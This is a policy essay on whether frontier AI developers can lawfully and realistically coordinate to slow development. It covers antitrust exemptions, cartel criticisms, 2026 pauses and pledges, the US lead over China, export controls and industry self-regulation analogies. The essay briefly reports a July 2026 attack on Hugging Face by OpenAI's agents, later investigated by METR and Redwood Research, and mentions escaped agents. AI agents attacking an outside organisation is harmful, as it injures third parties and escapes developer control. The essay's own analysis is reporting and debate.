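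Felstead also considers an exemption for sharing information. A 2015 statute already lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks and help one another respond without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for dangers from frontier models. It would cover information and assistance intended to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk. Felstead supports the idea. The exemption would remove most doubts about whether developers can legally share incident reports, but a court might not count a promise to slow down as information or assistance.

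A developer can ask the Department of Justice for a business review without waiting for Congress. The developer describes its plan, and the department either says whether it intends to sue or declines to answer. In 2025, Felstead knew of no legal obstacle to requesting a review, but suspected that developers had avoided it because a refusal to answer would increase their uncertainty and their fear of an investigation. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention and doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

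Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer more protection. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence, and gives the companies involved a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead leaves this possibility to future research. Section 708 could in principle cover a slowdown, but only if a President saw slower AI development as good for national defence.

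The two agencies have had no general guidance in place since December 2024, when they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Under the "safety zones" in those guidelines, the agencies presumed that cooperation was lawful if the partners together had no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three other independent efforts could replace theirs. The largest AI developers would probably not have qualified. Felstead wants new guidelines to protect safety research explicitly. The agencies asked the public for suggestions between February and May 2026 and were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

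### Europe

EU law starts from a similar prohibition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development, so an agreement on the pace of development would be an obvious target. The article also allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The EU exempts some categories of agreement in advance, including many for joint research. Felstead notes that, under the regulation on research, joint work is expected to bring the greatest benefits when partners contribute different skills or assets.

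European law is stricter in one respect. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) cites a senior Commission official's view that the authorities can act against collusion through pricing software without proving a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough. On that reasoning, developers that privately tell one another how long they plan to wait could be at risk even if they promise nothing.

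The developers' public requests in 2026 concerned American law. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so companies that sell models in Europe would also need any agreement to satisfy Article 101.

### What developers asked for in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. NDTV Profit reports that he cited airlines as an example of rivals that help one another with safety. Amodei and Lehane may have been referring to different kinds of conversations, since comparing safety tests carries much less legal risk than negotiating a limit on the pace of AI development.

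Some requests covered more than conversations between developers. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from competition law for a coordinated slowdown.

The first public reaction from a serving regulator was hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that he was giving his personal opinion and said the President would set the government's AI policy.

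Stanley Woodward, who runs the Department of Justice's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety, and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that his department was considering guidance, and that Woodward referred to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies told companies that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law if properly designed.

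That statement is a good model for incident reports and tests, but it covers technical information, not decisions about what to build or when. Guidance is also more limited than an exemption. The agencies can say how they will use their own powers, and courts may find their reasoning persuasive, but only Congress can create a new exemption.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a report that legislators had added this proposal to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption there earlier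 in the year. It is unclear whether the provision survived later negotiations. As reported, it would let developers warn one another about a dangerous model but would not let them agree to stop building it.

No guidance appears to have followed by early December, which left developers with a sceptical answer on an exemption and an invitation to discuss particular plans. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts would have been satisfied with guidance and opposed a special exemption. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Even experts chosen by a business lobby, then, had little enthusiasm for exempting companies. The Democrats who won both houses of Congress in November may be more open to an exemption, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the legislators who will lead its committees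 have promised closer oversight of AI companies.

### The charge of an AI cartel

The sharpest attack was *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative in October. The column accepts that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but focuses on who would gain from his proposals. Developers spend enormous sums on training because they fear a rival will overtake them. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without that fear.

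The column gives two precedents from American history. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help. His plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, which the column compares to rules that apply only to frontier developers. In the second example, railway companies lobbied for the publication of their rates, which helped them keep prices up by making it easy to catch a company giving secret discounts.

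The railway example is the most troubling for supporters of a pacing agreement. Cartels and safety agreements both fail if members can cheat unnoticed, so embedded evaluators and records of computing power could help enforce either.

The column also raises concerns about what would happen to models outside the agreement. Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents because of Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity questions, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. The column suggests that regulation may really be aimed at open models like GLM, and that coordination with China would remove the other main source of cheap competition.

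Some of the column's evidence is weaker. It claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, but Anthropic's announcement describes an investment of at least $1 billion by each company. It also alleges that METR has indirect ties to Anthropic through a donor. That allegation needs independent confirmation, but the argument about who profits from a slowdown doesn't depend on it. The column attributes the desire for a slowdown partly to the developers' losses, yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was winning the race. A company in that position has a different motive to slow everyone down, which is to preserve its lead.

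Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects that he trusts the industry to regulate itself, and that all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Without such powers, he expects the relationship between evaluators and AI developers to be closer to that between the auditor Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

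Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned that much, the money would probably come from people who had invested in Anthropic. If they earned a fifth of that, they would sooner or later apply for jobs at the company they were assessing. He would rather see the government act, and thinks the FTC could already do far more to hold developers responsible for harm.

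Smaller competitors have their own reasons to object to an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests must not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among legislators. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and want a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has better leadership.

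### How strong are the replies?

Former officials supported the critics on legal grounds. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, said that developers need no exemption for genuine work on safety and security because the law doesn't prohibit it. The lawyer Evan Miller agrees that developers have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

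An article in Lawfare argues, however, that the mere possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies even from cooperation that courts would allow. It adds that this matters more in AI than elsewhere because competition already rewards developers for neglecting safety. Fear of lawsuits could plausibly stop a company from sharing unreleased test results. It is a less convincing reason for avoiding all cooperation, because the largest developers have exchanged warnings through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025 without an exemption. Kanter's assurance also doesn't cover agreements on the pace of development, which are the kind of cooperation most likely to be illegal.

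A slowdown that benefits developers isn't necessarily a cartel. Any voluntary safety agreement must benefit its members in some way, or they won't keep it. The source of the benefit matters, because members of a cartel gain at their customers' expense whether or not there is any danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, two firms that faced no danger would earn less by pacing than by racing, so pacing benefits them only because it prevents a disaster. However, the model doesn't count the money that developers would save on training, which could make a slowdown attractive even to companies that thought the risk was small.

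### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Regulators can't directly observe executives' intentions, but they can examine the terms of an agreement. Several features would make an agreement easier to defend, although a determined cartel could imitate most of them.

| Feature | Why it helps | How a cartel could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Published terms | Customers and rivals can object | Publish a rule that suits the members |
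| An outside body applies the limit | Competitors don't control each other's output | Choose and pay a friendly body |
| No exchange of prices or product plans | Members still compete on everything else | Pass hints through public statements |
| A safety condition and an end date | Restraint lasts only as long as the danger | Keep renewing the agreement |
| Membership open on equal terms | Newcomers can take part | Make compliance too expensive for them |
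| Savings go to alignment research | Members don't profit by spending less | Relabel ordinary research as safety work |

The rule against discussing products is the hardest to apply to a speed limit on capabilities work, because the date of a training run largely determines when the product will be ready. Developers could report their plans separately to an auditor, who would tell the others only whether each company had complied. This would stop the talks from becoming a way to coordinate product launches, though it wouldn't make the limit itself lawful.

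Committing the savings to alignment research would do most to answer the accusation in The American Conservative. It would also help keep freed computing power from going to customers instead. If a developer saved $1 billion by postponing a training run and had to spend all of it on alignment, it would have no financial reason to exaggerate the danger. It might still want to hold back a rival, so open membership and an outside judge would remain important.

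A law that set the pace would remove most of the antitrust problem, and Amodei considers regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method. American courts generally let competitors lobby together for such a law. Legislators would still have to guard against the problem Gomez raised, because companies that can't lawfully agree on a rule among themselves could lobby Congress to impose it.

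## Is coordination among developers a realistic goal?

A lawful agreement achieves nothing if developers refuse to make it or drop it when it becomes burdensome. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect this, but for years few of them examined the question closely. AI Impacts' 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticised people in AI safety for discussing coordination at some later stage, such as deployment, but rarely considering work to slow AI down immediately. Since then, developers have made, kept and broken enough promises to test this pessimism.

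### Pausing alone and pausing together

A developer that pauses because it found a fault in its own safeguards is not coordinating with anyone, since it would pause whatever its rivals did. Most developers that slowed down in 2026 did so alone.

| Date | What happened | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 16 companies promise in Seoul to set limits on risk | They promised together, but each set its own limits |
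| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate | Yes, a pause would now depend on its lead |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | No |
| September 2026 | Heads of several developers endorse pacing | Yes, but they agreed on no particular pace |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | No |
| November 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run | No |

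Amodei believes that one company's example can still move the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The pledge on embedded evaluators fits his account, since Altman matched it within a day. However, OpenAI then gave its evaluators much narrower access than Altman had promised. Embedded evaluators also hardly slow a developer down, whereas postponing a training run does. Anthropic announced its postponement on 30 November, too recently for anyone to know whether rivals will copy it.

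Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions, and thought companies were still not using the extra time to introduce serious preventative controls.

### Commercial pressure

Developers earn money by having better models than their rivals, so a company that slows down alone can expect to lose customers, and later perhaps staff and investors. The sums are large, with roughly 40% of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without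 knowing whether rival developers follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit reports.

OpenAI has paused work more than once, and it would have done less if it cared only about beating its rivals. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. It also put off its plans to sell shares in 2026 while that work continued, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

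Developers also lose money and reputation when their models cause harm, which gives them a selfish incentive to be somewhat cautious. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shifted opinion across the industry, and Altman, until then a leading advocate of speed, began to talk about pacing. But this incentive weakens as memories of the harm fade.

Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted it. The company had raised its own standards for security and alignment and moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders from other work, to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

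Tech Trenches makes a good case for doubting how much Anthropic gave up. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November as planned, so the delay affected a training run that customers would not have noticed for months. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

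A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the company probably did move the date, as Tech Trenches accepts. METR's staff inside Anthropic may also be able to see when training begins. The same column mentions a larger sacrifice by Anthropic, which held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thinks this gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Still, a six-week wait by a company near the top of the rankings is weak evidence of whether it would wait a year while a rival overtook it.

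Google's conduct in the same months is the sceptics' best recent example. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's September proposal. Yet Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding work back. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google had no agreement to break. Anthropic was also releasing models, and release dates are a poor guide to the pace of development because a model released in October finished its main training earlier. But if Google gained ground while the other two paused, that would make their next pause harder to justify to investors.

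### Promises that lapse when they become costly

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. So, on paper, most of the world's leading developers have already agreed to stop under certain conditions.

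The promise restrained them very little. Most of the leading developers published frameworks, though several signatories missed the deadline. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to penalise one that ignored them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the model's safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its promises, and it faced no further consequences.

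Anthropic had made an older and firmer pledge in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is hard to reconcile with what the company signed in Seoul, unless it sets its thresholds so high that its models never reach them.

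Anthropic, which has an unusual reputation for caution, withdrew a promise as the danger it was meant for came closer. Sceptics can fairly say that other developers would do the same. But the promise bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did. The new wording suggests that Anthropic's willingness to pause depends on its competitors, and an agreement that bound them too would remove its reason for backing out. In June, Anthropic said that a pause would need the leading developers to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

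A conditional promise can also be easy to make. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June position "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. An assurance contract has the same weakness if it depends on a company that everyone knows won't sign. Specificity distinguishes a sincere offer from an empty one. Others can take up an offer that names the rivals that must join, the length of the delay and the inspector the developer would accept, but no developer had made one by early December.

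OpenAI's perplexity proposal comes closest, but it names no verifier. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal also sets no penalty for crossing a limit and gives governments no specific role. Without those details, OpenAI's limits would have the same faults as the Seoul commitments. Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability, so the two companies at least agree on part of what a written agreement would need to include.

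### How many developers have to agree?

An agreement to delay capabilities work has to include only the developers that would reach a dangerous level of capability before the delay ended. The Seoul commitments had 16 signatories at first and more later, but most of them could not build the most dangerous models even if they tried. Coordination is therefore more realistic than it would be if all of them had to hold back.

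Suppose three leading developers agree to delay a dangerous capability by six months, but a fourth, four months behind them, refuses to join. The fourth company will reach the capability four months after the leaders would have, so the agreement provides only four months of safety. The remaining two months of delay only give the lead to the company that refused. If that company were a year behind, its refusal would make no difference.

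By this reasoning only a few members are essential, though nobody knows exactly how many. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Google's autumn releases suggest that it belongs in that group too. Meta is probably the most awkward case, because it is close to the frontier and Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination. Its models rank above the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score from many tests, so it is probably less than seven months behind the leader.

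An American law would bind Meta whether or not it agreed, which is one reason Amodei and many of his critics prefer legislation to a contract. But such a law can't bind a developer in China or recall a model that anyone can download.

### Rivals abroad and the size of the lead

American developers could slow down briefly and stay ahead of China, depending on the size of their lead. If they lead by seven months, a two-month delay leaves them in front, though estimates of the lead vary. The common argument that slowing down is pointless because China would not slow down is too simple, because it doesn't account for this lead.

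| Gap | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between leading American developers | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei |
| American lead over Chinese models | 6 to 12 months | Amodei |
| The same, by date of public release | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, allowing for unreleased American models | About 9 months | ChinaTalk |
| The same, if Chinese developers could not learn from American work | 13 to 14 months | ChinaTalk |
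| Frontier over open models | 3 to 6 months in September, perhaps 9 later | Tom's Hardware |

The two ChinaTalk figures and the Epoch figure come from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the most careful treatment of the question so far. Many of the best open models are Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in how the index is calculated.

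The proposed delays range from trivial to far longer than the lead.

| Delay | Length | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 13.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay, if all its progress stopped | 6 weeks | 20% | 10% |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days after each large improvement, on Lifland's estimate | About 2 months | 29% | 15% |
| The shorter of Amodei's "extra year or two" | 12 months | 171% | 89% |
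| The longer | 24 months | 343% | 178% |

American developers could certainly delay by six weeks without losing their lead. If Lifland is right that such a delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it would use up much less of that lead than the table suggests, but it would also give alignment researchers very little extra time. Delays long enough to make a real difference to alignment would exceed the American lead, unless something slows Chinese developers too.

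ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they rely on American progress. They train on answers from American models (distillation), buy the same training data months later at a fraction of the price, and copy methods that others have already shown to work. The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers' greater computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes half of it. If American companies released each model six months later, their Chinese rivals would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

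How a slowdown works therefore matters a great deal. Holding back releases protects the lead best, but it doesn't slow research inside the company, where recursive self-improvement would happen. Limiting the computing power or AI labour that goes into capability research would do more for alignment but reduce the lead more, though the loss could be smaller than it sounds. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. If that advantage accounts for 13 months of their lead, and each halving of it shortens the lead by the same amount, then American developers could move half of their computing power to other work and lose a little over three months.

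Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI races since the early 2010s, made the strongest case against an American slowdown in a May 2025 discussion of *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* He supports an international agreement but worries that slowing down early without one would use up the American lead before it is most needed. Developers might find clear signs of danger in a later model and want six months to deal with them, but by then a rival would be only weeks behind. A commenter called Larks suggested three ways he might be wrong. China could end up so far ahead that it had time to be careful, it could relax because the US had, or it could slow down because it had no one to follow. Shulman thought the third had some truth but that the gap would still narrow overall.

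ChinaTalk's figures partly support both. They suggest that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress, as Larks proposed, but also that limits on computing power would use up a good part of the lead. Shulman's argument is a reason to save long delays for when the evidence of danger is strong. It is much weaker against steps that take weeks, or against work such as better security, which makes it harder for a rival to catch up by theft.

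### Can export controls buy time?

The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing Chinese developers directly. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals provide about a fifth of China's computing power for AI, and a third of what it can use for the most advanced models. Adding six months to the seven-month lead would make it thirteen months, just enough to cover a year's delay.

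Early reports suggest that the restrictions are having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

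These gains could easily shrink. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and that the department will judge requests case by case. ChinaTalk doubts whether the department will enforce the rule at all. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, and one consultant told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether these can support long training runs.

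Controls on China's access to computing power lengthen the American lead, which lets American developers delay without China's consent, but they may also make China less likely to agree to slow down. Controls could be enough for a delay of up to about a year. If alignment needs many years, as Lifland believes, the delay will eventually require China's cooperation.

### Governments that want to win

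Washington has been the most openly hostile to a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal that month. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An antitrust exemption or a pacing law for developers would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress.

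His administration has acted less consistently than he has spoken. In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline within three days of its release, after a private letter from the Commerce Department restricted foreign access, according to guests on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Access did not return for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). So the government will hold back a model when it sees an immediate threat to security, even if this somewhat disadvantages American companies, but it has not accepted that the overall speed of research is such a threat.

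The Democrats' victory in November makes a law more likely to reach Trump's desk, though he could still veto it. Some legislators were discussing a special Senate committee on AI, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

Chinese state media reacted to Amodei's essay with suspicion. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which called it an attempt to curb China's development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wants tighter chip controls as well as a slowdown, so a Chinese reader could understandably take it that way. However, this reaction to one American's plan is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept from the American government. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, an American rush to beat China could cause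 China to start racing.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue. Neither the channel nor the talks limit anyone's research. Amodei applauded the channel, but it is a more preliminary step than any of the possible agreements he had ranked by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models for such dangers before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

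### Do developers lobby for restraint?

Some sceptics doubt that there is a coordination problem to solve. Matthew Barnett argued on 11 May 2025, in the same discussion as Shulman, that an AI catastrophe would kill the engineers and investors who caused it along with everyone else. Developers can't pass extinction on to other people the way a factory passes on its pollution. The benefits of AI would also be widely shared. On this view, each developer already weighs most of what society would weigh and races because it thinks the risk is worth taking, so its disagreement with safety advocates is about facts.

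The conclusion doesn't follow from shared danger alone. Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose everything in a disaster, yet at intermediate levels of risk they can still end up in a race that neither wants. Barnett's argument about beliefs is stronger. A developer that thinks the risk is very low would move fast even if it had no rivals, and it would have no interest in an agreement.

His view can be tested. If developers wanted collective restraint but felt unable to slow down alone, they would be lobbying for rules that slow everyone, while moving as fast as they can until they get them. There was little sign of such lobbying in May 2025, and news reports then and for months afterwards showed the opposite. That October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described an industry campaign for a federal law to override state AI rules, backed by new political funds from Meta and others.

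Some developers met the test in 2026. In June, Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. In July, Altman said that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped word the letter in which employees asked for it. By December, the heads of both companies had published proposals for limits on their own industry. These actions contradict a strict version of Barnett's claim, that developers would not seek collective restraint at all.

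But their lobbyists and chief executives have not always wanted the same things. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Such a law would have applied to OpenAI's rivals too, so fear of being overtaken doesn't explain the opposition. OpenAI might reply that it prefers one national rule to many local ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a federal draft much weaker than the principles Amodei later set out.

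Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't believe Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Mowshowitz suggests a fairer test, which is to ask Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but his concern that authoritarian states might develop the technology first would not apply in that case. If he would still refuse, he disagrees with supporters of a long pause partly about the risk itself, as Barnett would predict. The evidence from 2026 is better for a shorter slowdown. Both companies have publicly asked for one, in terms that critics can hold them to. If a bill included a real speed limit, observers could see how much money and effort the companies would spend to support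 it.

### What players did in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise that simulates the race to build AI that would transform society. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and spend resources on research and policy as they compete. An independent specialist held structured interviews with the three senior facilitators about 43 games, which took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours.

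The facilitators found that companies in the games usually raced each other. The players running them stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Teams usually cooperated only when a government nationalised companies or formed a partnership with them. Even when teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most frequent events. Governments mostly reacted late.

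But teams with strong reasons to compete did reach agreements, and the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between them. The facilitators came to see joint safety research as more important than they had thought, and to believe that good outcomes often required states with opposed ideologies to guarantee each other's autonomy.

This is suggestive evidence at best. The findings are the facilitators' recollections, not a count of what happened in each game. The designers built the game partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so its rules assume a race towards dangerous technology. Players also risk nothing if they lose. A real chief executive answers to shareholders, which might make cooperation harder, but also has years to build trust and could die in a catastrophe. The pattern does match 2026 in one respect, since companies endorsed restraint and looked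 to governments for the means to enforce it.

### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

American chemical manufacturers tried self-regulation without penalties when they adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required members to commit to codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. For more than a decade, the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

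In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies did. They suggest that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants released about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. But they also found that membership made accidents much less likely.

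Chemical companies had their own reasons to prevent explosions, which damage a company's own plant and make the whole industry look dangerous. Pollution mostly harms other people, and slowly, so the companies had less reason to reduce it. If AI developers behave in the same way, a voluntary scheme might work quite well against escaped agents and failed kill switches but do little about a race whose harms are spread across everyone.

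The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had stronger backing from the start. American operators founded it in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, because they understood that another accident at any plant could shut down every plant. Its inspectors grade each plant and show the industry's chief executives how their plants compare.

Peer pressure was not always enough even there. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. The institute's criticism helped force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown. The regulator made the other operators' disapproval matter, and the institute knew more about how the plant was run than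 the regulator did.

AI developers have reason to fear one another's accidents, as nuclear operators did, but two differences make coordination harder for them. Most nuclear operators of that time had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers to their neighbours when a plant closed for repairs. And no American regulator can yet shut down a frontier developer's training run for carelessness. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start without government oversight, so it looks more like Responsible Care in 1988 than the nuclear institute in 1979. Outside inspectors and a real power to exclude members would improve it. Backing from a regulator would help more, but Congress would have to create that regulator.

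## Should safety organisations spend their effort on this?

Safety organisations should work on coordination only if they can add something that developers and governments can't, and if doing so does more good than the alternatives. They can't shut down a training run, fine a developer or sign an agreement on its behalf. They also have few staff, and anyone working on coordination has less time for alignment research or lobbying for a law.

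### What outsiders can add

A developer that invites its rivals to discuss a slower pace may seem to be protecting its lead. A government can call the same meeting, but companies may say little in front of a body that could regulate them. A non-profit host has less at stake, although its presence doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. In 2022 Olivia Jimenez and Akash Wasil, who wanted more people to work on slowing AI down, ran a one-day strategy retreat with a few employees of leading developers. They did not mention any resulting agreement.

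Outsiders can draft standards quickly because they don't need a board or a legislature to approve each sentence. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was published after about a week's work. It proposes controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability, first in the United States and later through international agreements. It describes these ideas as tentative, and none had become federal law by December. Other drafting is slower and closer to the industry. For example, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that a body called Appia plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply.

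So far, safety organisations have the most to show for their work as evaluators. Besides placing staff inside developers, METR worked with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, on the first independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They published a 91-page report on 26 August 2026. Few people would have trusted OpenAI's own account of its agents' behaviour as much.

Work on verification tools has produced the least so far. Developers have little reason to build tools for inspecting themselves, so outsiders have an opportunity to build them, but most of the chip-based methods are still only designs. METR's measurement of Anthropic's research speed is in some sense a working tool, but it isn't yet precise enough to enforce a limit.

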